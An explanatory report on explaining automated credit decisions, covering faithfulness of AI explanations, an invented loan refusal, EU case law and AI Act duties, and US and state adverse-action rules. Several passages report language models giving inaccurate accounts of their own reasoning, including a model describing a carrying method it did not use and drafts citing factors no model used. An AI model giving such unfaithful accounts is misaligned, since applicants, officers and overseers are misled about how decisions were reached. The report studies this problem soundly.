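# Explaining AI decisions: legal requirements, decision records, source attribution and the faithfulness of stated reasons

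## What counts as an explanation of an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or substantially shapes, such as a bank's refusal of a loan or an employer's rejection of a job application. Laws in many countries require organisations to explain such decisions, and a research field called explainable AI, or XAI, provides methods for doing so. The idea predates the name, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with its own explanation component. MYCIN ran on rules that people had written, so it could print the rules it had used. Much of the software now used in decisions about people runs on patterns that a computer extracted from data, so it often has no written rule to print.

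The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes or writes after the decision. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the remedy for one complex system is to add another. The second system can produce a clear and sensible account that does not match what the first one did, and most readers have no way to tell. The central question in this subject is whether an explanation describes what the system did or only sounds right.

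### An invented loan refusal

In an invented case, a loan applicant earns 32,000 a year, spends 45% of it on debts, has been in the job for 8 months and has missed two payments. A scoring model gives the application 240 points, below the pass mark of 300. A language model reads the file and drafts a recommendation with reasons. A loan officer signs the refusal. The lender is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI systems. It may have bought both systems from a provider, the organisation that built them.

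When an applicant asks why a lender made an automated decision, the lender could give at least four quite different answers, and people call all of them explanations.

An explanation could describe how the system works in general: what information the scoring model uses, how it adds up points, and when the officer gets involved. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) compares this to explaining gravity or how to bake a cake, without reference to a particular cake. XAI researchers call this a global explanation, while a local explanation covers a single output. The two can identify different factors as the most important. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income across all cases, while credit history decides the case at hand. An applicant given only the global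 explanation would try to improve their income instead of their credit history.

Or the lender could explain why the system made this particular decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that an explanation of this kind must answer at least one of three questions, namely what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes. In the invented case, the applicant might ask whether the debts or the missed payments counted more against them, whether they would have passed with one missed payment instead of two, or why a colleague on the same salary got a loan last month.

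Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, usually without naming the other thing. "Why did you refuse me?" might mean "rather than lend" or "rather than offer me a smaller sum", and the right answer may differ. Miller also concluded that people expect one or two causes, not the full set. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why the system denied someone credit from asking why that person is a poor credit risk. A scoring model can work well using proxies. In the lender's old files, missed payments may correlate with later default without causing it, so a true account of the score can still be a poor account of the applicant's finances.

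The applicant may care less about the reasoning than about the records and sources behind it. They may want to know which accounts the two missed payments belong to, who reported them, and which documents were in the file when the language model read it. Answering these questions requires provenance, a record of where data or an output came from and what happened to it on the way. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, treats this as a separate type of explanation, the "data explanation", and notes that people need it to challenge a decision based on incorrect input. If one of the missed payments is somebody else's, explaining how the total of 240 was calculated won't reveal the error, because the arithmetic is still correct.

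Finally, the lender could argue that the refusal was justified. Miller defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes the same distinction in law, following the legal scholar Malgieri: an explanation identifies the factors that led to a decision, and a justification adds why the decision was right and just.

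Górski thinks consumers most need the justification for a decision. This view draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (the public reasons for it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a record of firing neurons. Górski wants banks to meet a similar standard because customers can do nothing with weights and formulas.

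A justification can be reasonable and still have nothing to do with how the refusal came about. The lender in the invented case could point to the 45% of income that goes on debts, and most people would accept that, even if the score had depended on something else. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that truthfully tells a rejected applicant that higher income, longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have brought approval, but doesn't mention that being a man would have done so too. If the bank only had to justify its refusal, it could leave that out. So the applicant also needs an account of what happened. The ICO guidance asks for both: evidence that the organisation acted responsibly in designing and using the system, and the reasoning behind the particular outcome.

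### Why the reasons do not come attached

A conventional credit scorecard is about as transparent as these systems get. Analysts sort each characteristic into bands, fit a standard statistical formula (logistic regression) to past loans, and turn the result into points for each band. A sample scorecard in Poretschkin's *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) gives 8 points for a clean record on payments 30 to 59 days late, deducts 13 for one such lapse, and deducts 29 for two or more. The model adds up the points and the lender compares the total with a pass mark. People chose the form of that calculation, and the data determined only the numbers. In gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, the data shape the branching rules too. This method now dominates credit benchmarks, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026).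 Yet even a scorecard outputs a number without a reason. To explain why a score of 240 is 60 points below the pass mark, someone first has to decide whom to compare the applicant with, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. Applicants who passed are one choice, and a different comparison group can yield different reasons.

A language model writes its answer a word or so at a time, and each word comes from billions of computations whose settings developed in training on large amounts of text. It contains no written rule about debt and income that an inspector could look up. When asked for its reasons, it produces more text by the same process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model ran two computations in parallel, one for the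 rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They guess that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do sums some other way. This was a small model solving a simple problem, and the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation. Still, something similar could easily happen with a loan file, because a model that has learned how people write about credit refusals can write a good explanation whatever led to its recommendation.

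In the invented case, the score and the draft come from different systems. If the lender presents the language model's reasons as the reasons for the score, it is presenting a guess about how another system works. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tested such guesses by having language models rank the features behind two credit models. Without measurements from the credit models, the language models' rankings only partly matched the measured ones. The paper attributes this to language models falling back on general knowledge of what tends to matter in lending.

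The officer's signature doesn't show that the draft explains the refusal accurately either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note from the psychological literature that people are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons for their decisions afterwards, so the officer's own account may be no better than the draft.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness should be kept distinct. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either one without the other.

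Suppose the draft in the invented case gave "insufficient savings" as a reason, but the file contained no savings balance and neither model used one. The reason would be plausible, since 45% of the applicant's income goes on debts, and the applicant might in fact have too little saved. It would still be a false explanation of the refusal, because savings played no part in the decision. Now suppose the lender instead sent a printout of every intermediate value in the scoring model's calculation. The printout would be entirely faithful, but the applicant would be unable to make sense of it. Martens and colleagues include both failures in their credit examples. In one, the stated reason is "employment stability", which the model never used. In the other, a rejected layperson receives raw output from SHAP, a technique that divides a score among its inputs.

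The misleading sentence about savings is a worse failure than the unintelligible printout. An applicant given the printout at least knows that they have not understood it, while one who believes the sentence may save for a year, reapply and be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. That may hold for a fitness app, but it is hard to see how it could hold for a credit refusal, where the applicant will plan around the stated reason.

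Reading an explanation carefully will not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure plausibility, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful. Their example is a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the answer, even though none of the highlights would describe anything the model did.

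Experiments also show that faithfulness and agreement with people do not always improve together. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models propose edits to a text that would change their own decision about it, so faithfulness could be checked directly by testing whether each edit changed the decision. A "rationale-guided" prompt made the edits smaller and closer to what human annotators would pick, but less faithful. Larger models did better on both faithfulness and agreement with people.

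A model's stated reasons can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. Explanations from the best performers corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But in one driving dilemma from the same study, the model swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, contrary to what its explanation implied. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg had urged the field to treat it that way, arguing that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn", and asked when an explanation is faithful *enough* for a given use. The answer depends a good deal on who will use the explanation.

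### Who is asking

The applicant wants to contest the refusal or to get a different result next time. To contest it, she needs reasons specific enough to check against bank statements. To get a different result, she needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. These explanations are easy to misread even when they are correct. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in an account whose bank advises raising the balance to 14,000. She works out that she can save the difference in two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above 14,000 would work just as well. If the model is complicated enough, both assumptions can fail, and she could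 not tell this from the advice.

The loan officer has to decide whether to sign, and may later have to pass the reasons on. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), such decision-makers need appropriate trust, which includes knowing when to withhold it. A fluent draft can make that harder. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A list of the information the two models did and did not have would probably help the officer more than another well-written paragraph.

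An auditor compares many refusals to look for patterns that no single applicant could see, such as whether the lender treats a 45% debt burden consistently. The auditor can use technical detail that would confuse the applicant, along with records of the data and model versions used.

Courts examine a decision after something has gone wrong. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency, treats lawyers and expert witnesses as a separate group. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that in many US civil cases, the person complaining first presents evidence of a mistaken decision, and the other side must then produce an innocent explanation or concede the error. In a lending case, an opponent can test the lender's stated reason against the file. "Insufficient savings" would be hard to defend if the file contained no savings figure.

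## Establishing what European Union law requires

A loan applicant in the European Union who asks a lender for reasons can rely on three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 25 May 2018. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, formally Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers most consumer loans. Each contains a right to some kind of explanation, but they apply to different decisions. The applicant's rights depend on whether the lender used personal data, whether software alone made the decision, how seriously the decision affects her, and whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

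### When a score is already a decision

It is usually easy to establish that a credit decision involves personal data, since income, debts and missed payments all relate to an identifiable person. It is nearly as easy to establish that the effect is serious enough. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and the legislators gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

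The first dispute is usually whether software took the decision alone, because Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. A lender can try to avoid these requirements by adding an employee at the end of the process and claiming that the employee made the decision.

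The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

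In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the CJEU held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse credit in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if the bank makes the final choice.

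The CJEU also reasoned that if only the lender counted as taking the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant. The lender might have to explain it but could not, because it generally does not have the information. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

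People affected by an Article 22 decision have an additional right of access under Article 15(1)(h). They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and for the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The word "explanation" is in neither article and appears only in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own.

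In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued from this that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of an individual decision. On their reading, people could learn how a system worked in general, and the passage in the recital was not binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if a person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. On the first, narrower reading, the lender in the invented case could describe its scoring model in general terms without explaining why this applicant got 240 points.

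The CJEU settled the question in 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract that cost 10 euros a month.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with CK, an Austrian customer, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency appealed, claiming trade secrecy.

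On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that this did not enable her to understand how her score was produced. The ruling became final, but the agency provided nothing more. CK applied to have the ruling enforced, and the City Council of Vienna refused because it considered that the agency had already done enough.

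CK then sued in the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed something odd. The information the agency had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose, and the expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that the agency had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
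- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the rest of the information was accurate. The Vienna court thought the right of access would be useless without a way to check, since any organisation could supply incorrect information. It referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

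On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The court reasoned that people need this information to express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. An organisation must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to reach the specific result. The court took the words "procedure" and "principles" from the Czech and Polish versions of the regulation, which use them where the English version has "logic".

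The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that an organisation cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The organisation must still give an explanation when its system is complex. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. In the invented loan case, the lender might state whether one missed payment instead of two would have raised the score from 240 to at least 300.

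The judges said that CK could use her right of access to obtain the profile the agency had sent to the operator if the agency had never shown it to her. If her two seemingly contradictory scores really did differ, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had reached the unfavourable score.

### How far a person can check the explanation

The phrase "actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful. A sensible account of a different calculation would not meet this requirement, even if the account fitted the outcome well. CK's case shows the risk of accepting a plausible explanation. Equal weighting is a plausible description of how a credit score is calculated, but the score given with that description cannot have been the reason for the refusal.

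CK could tell that something was wrong only because a very good rating did not fit with a refusal. If the agency had sent her a poor score with the same sentence about equal weighting, she would have had nothing to compare it with. The Vienna court had raised this problem by asking whether the information must be broad enough for the person to determine if the decision was really based on it. The CJEU considered that question together with the ones about content. On verification, it pointed out that people can check their personal data under the general right of access. That would let the invented applicant find out if one of the missed payments belonged to somebody else, but not whether the lender's account of the calculation was true.

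A counterfactual explanation is easier to test than a list of reasons because it makes a definite prediction. Someone with the model and the file can remove one missed payment, run the calculation again and see whether the score reaches 300. The applicant can't do this because she doesn't have the model. She could pay off some debt and reapply, but by then her job tenure would have changed and the lender might be using a new model. A true counterfactual can also be selective, as in the example from Martens and colleagues where the bank left out the effect of being a man.

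A supervisory authority is better placed because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain from the lender all the information it needs for its tasks. With access to the model, it could rerun the case, but only if the lender still has the data and the model version it used at the time.

The standard's two requirements can also conflict, because an explanation must be concise and must describe what the organisation actually did. A scorecard with a dozen characteristics allows both. With gradient-boosted trees, any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the calculation, and the CJEU did not say how much an organisation may omit. It did cite guidelines under which the organisation need not disclose the full algorithm. An organisation therefore seems to be allowed to simplify the real calculation but not to describe a different one. The judgment does not address post-hoc explanations,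 which fall somewhere between the two because they only approximate the model.

### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law went further by generally denying people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret.

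The CJEU rejected that rule because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case, and a member state may not fix the result in advance. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the neighbouring scores on the Vienna expert's list. The person may receive only part of the material, but the GDPR's recitals warn against refusing all information.

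This route partly makes up for the weakness in verification. An authority could compare the agency's explanation with the formula and find the explanation false without CK seeing the formula. But the route is slow, and few people would persist as long as CK did over 10 euros a month. More than five years passed between CK's win in October 2019 and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

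A lender that bought its scoring model has to answer the applicant, but the formula may be a secret known only to the provider. Unless the purchase contract entitles the lender to that information, the lender may be unable to explain the decision or give the formula to a court.

### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Two newer laws give people a right to an explanation even when a human took part in the decision. The table compares them with the GDPR, in which "controller" means the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

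| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, with such effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
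| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| Who must answer | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer | The creditor |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 (unsettled) | 20 November 2026, through national law |

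Article 86 is the only one of the three that expressly covers the decision as a whole. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which may include a human's own reasons. The right covers the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, apart from critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. Under the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. For a loan, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive may therefore replace much of it. The right matters more in areas such as recruitment, which have no equivalent of the credit rules. There, a decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a manager reads an AI ranking before rejecting a candidate.

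The start date of Article 86 is uncertain because of a late change to the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the AI Omnibus), which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems (including logging), and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention.

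The postponement can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the legislators named the sections they wanted to delay and left Article 86 out. Annex III already identifies credit scoring as a covered use. On the second reading, the right has no effect until 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III. If that rule does not apply yet, arguably no system is legally high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the dates but does not address the question. The first reading follows the text of the postponement more closely, but the second fits the Act's structure better. A lender that waits until December 2027 to comply risks breaching Article 86 if the first reading is correct.

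The Consumer Credit Directive is more explicit. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the creditor for human intervention whenever assessing her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. She can then obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because a directive works through national legislation, the exact wording an applicant can invoke depends on where she lives. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt their legislation and had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

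### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would rewrite Article 22 so that it permits solely automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. At present, one can argue that an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if a human could have taken it. The amendments would rule out that argument. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

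The member states, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, were more cautious. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The clarification about necessity returned in the recitals of a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 22 June. Tar (2026), in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*, reported on 25 June that the presidency had withdrawn that draft for lack of support.

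The important proposed change for Article 15 is to Article 12(5), which governs when an organisation may refuse a request or charge for it. The Commission proposed to let organisations do either when people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The June draft of the Council of the EU would instead require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples were fairly extreme, such as someone who makes an access request in order to demand compensation afterwards. A lender might still accuse an applicant of abuse if she wants an explanation in order to get her loan, but she could answer that the CJEU has named contesting the decision as the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h).

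The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Until the two institutions adopt a final text, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

### The invented refusal under these rules

In the invented case, the lender used personal data: the applicant's income, debts, job tenure and payment history. The effect on her was the refusal of a loan.

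The lender could dispute that its points scorecard is a high-risk AI system, because the AI Act covers only systems with some capability to infer and a scorecard arguably just adds up numbers. It could hardly make that argument about the language model. If the lender uses that model to assess applicants' creditworthiness, the draft recommendation brings the refusal within Annex III even if the scorecard does not.

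The lender will argue that the officer's signature shows a human took the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. The applicant has a good reply under SCHUFA, because if scores below 300 lead to refusal in almost all cases, her score of 240 already decided the matter. The lender could object that SCHUFA involved a separate credit agency and that the CJEU was worried about a gap in protection between two companies, whereas here a single lender calculates the score and takes the decision. But the Court's broad definition of a decision did not rest on that gap alone. And if a routine signature were enough to avoid Article 22, the lender would also escape the duty to explain the logic, so the applicant would be no better off than OQ.

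A signature can still make a difference if the officer really reconsiders the case. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities treat human involvement as meaningful only when the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. So it matters how often officers depart from the score, and whether this officer opened the file. An officer who read only the language model's draft has compared it with the score, another automated output, without considering all the relevant data.

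The lender also has to be careful how it explains the refusal to the applicant. A letter saying that her score was too low is evidence that the score decided the outcome and that Article 22 applies. If the lender says instead that the officer weighed everything afresh, the score can't be the whole explanation, and the lender has to give the officer's reasons.

Where the new credit rules apply, the applicant can get an explanation without winning this argument. Automated processing played a part in the assessment, and that is enough under the Consumer Credit Directive, regardless of who signed the decision. She would do well to make a request under the GDPR at the same time, because the CJEU has already interpreted Article 15(1)(h) to require an account of what the lender actually did.

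## Establishing what other countries' laws require

In 1976, Congress amended the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, now the responsibility of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the details. The duty applies whether a person, a computer program or both made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by showing that a loan officer signed off, as it might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

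### The American adverse action notice

A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send the applicant an adverse action notice. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, the lender has 30 days after the application is complete to send it. The notice must either give the reasons for the decision or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help, and four has become the customary maximum.

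Regulation B expressly rules out telling an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. In the invented case, the lender could truthfully write that she scored 240 and needed 300, but she still wouldn't know whether to pay off debt, stay longer in her job or dispute the missed payments. A score alone also fails to serve the notice's two purposes. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress wanted the notice to discourage discrimination, since lenders would know that they had to explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake.

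The commentary also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason, even if it looks odd. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

When a lender combines a score with human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the lender in the invented case refuses everyone below 300, the reasons must come from the scorecard, and the notice can include a reason from the language model's draft only if the scorecard also scored that factor. If the applicant's score of 240 falls in a grey band where officers decide, the reasons must come from both stages. "Insufficient savings" would break the rule either way, because the file contains no savings figure.

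The notice can still be unhelpful. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Our applicant could probably guess that 8 months of employment was too short, but she would have a harder time guessing how the age of her car counted against her.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender refuses credit wholly or partly because of information in a consumer report, as the Federal Reserve Board explained when it revised the model notices. A consumer report is usually a file from a credit agency. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant.

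Key factors explain the credit score, whereas ECOA reasons explain the refusal. Someone with a good credit score might have lost a few points for opening a new card, but be refused because she had just changed jobs. The new card would be a key factor but not a reason for the refusal. The CFPB therefore does not accept key factors as a substitute for ECOA reasons. The FCRA notice is still useful because it names the credit agency and tells the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors. She could then find out from the report that one of the missed payments was somebody else's.

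### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate how accurately these approximate the model, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The footnote is more direct than anything in the CJEU's 2025 judgment, but it does not explain how to do the validation.

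In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders not to tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if it did not match the real reason. For example, a lender that had counted an applicant's profession against her could not just tick a box about insufficient income. If a lender had cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

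Both circulars remain withdrawn in late 2026. The CFPB withdrew them on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It identified no error in either circular and gave general reasons: it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. The CFPB described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the National Consumer Law Center's library still lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn.

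The withdrawal has a limited effect, because the circulars mostly applied rules that remain in force. Regulation B's appendix still bans ticking the closest box, and its commentary requires the stated reasons to be accurate. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit position that a model's complexity is no excuse for noncompliance, along with the footnote on validation. A lender could now argue that a reasonable approximation of its model is good enough, but the regulation makes no exception for complex models. The greater practical change is probably in enforcement, although applicants can still sue under ECOA themselves.

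A later rule, in effect from 21 July 2026, changed Regulation B itself. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule removed references to disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. The adverse action notice is not among these changes. On 29 October two organisations asked a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the rule survives, an applicant may still learn from a notice that a lender used a strange factor, but will find it harder to challenge that factor for disadvantaging one group.

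### California's rules and the gap for loans

From 1 January 2027, California will require many businesses to explain decisions they make with automated decision-making technology (ADMT). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these regulations with Colorado's new law. In California, a business must give notice before it uses ADMT for a significant decision about, for example, lending, housing or employment. It must generally also let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. There are exceptions, including for some hiring and admissions tools.

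Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed her information, what output it produced about her, and how the business used that output. This is more than a US lender has to put in an adverse action notice. The hypothetical applicant would learn her score of 240, the parameters behind it, and how the lender used it.

California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A reviewer who routinely signs off on the output without analysing it would not meet this test.

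The other limit, which matters more for loans, is that California's privacy statute exempts personal information that lenders handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. This exemption covers most of an ordinary loan file. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law, by contrast, applies to various data sets that California's ADMT rules exempt. California's new rules therefore offer more to someone rejected for a job than to someone refused a bank loan, who will usually get little beyond the federal notice.

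### Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. The new Act, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted that month that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The 2024 Act mainly aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. The new Act replaces much of that with duties to inform people and let them challenge decisions. It also drops the 2024 Act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated businesses, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

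The Act applies more broadly than California's rules, covering technology that makes, guides or assists a decision if it materially influences the result. In the invented case, the Act would apply even though an officer signed the refusal, as long as the score or the draft affected it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the Act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the deployer has 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person can then have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must first give the business 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

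The Act left the details to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. If a score was one of the reasons, deployers would have had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. A deployer that could not explain the principal reasons accurately would not have complied with the Act. The draft would have made binding much of what the CFPB had issued as guidance and then withdrawn in 2025.

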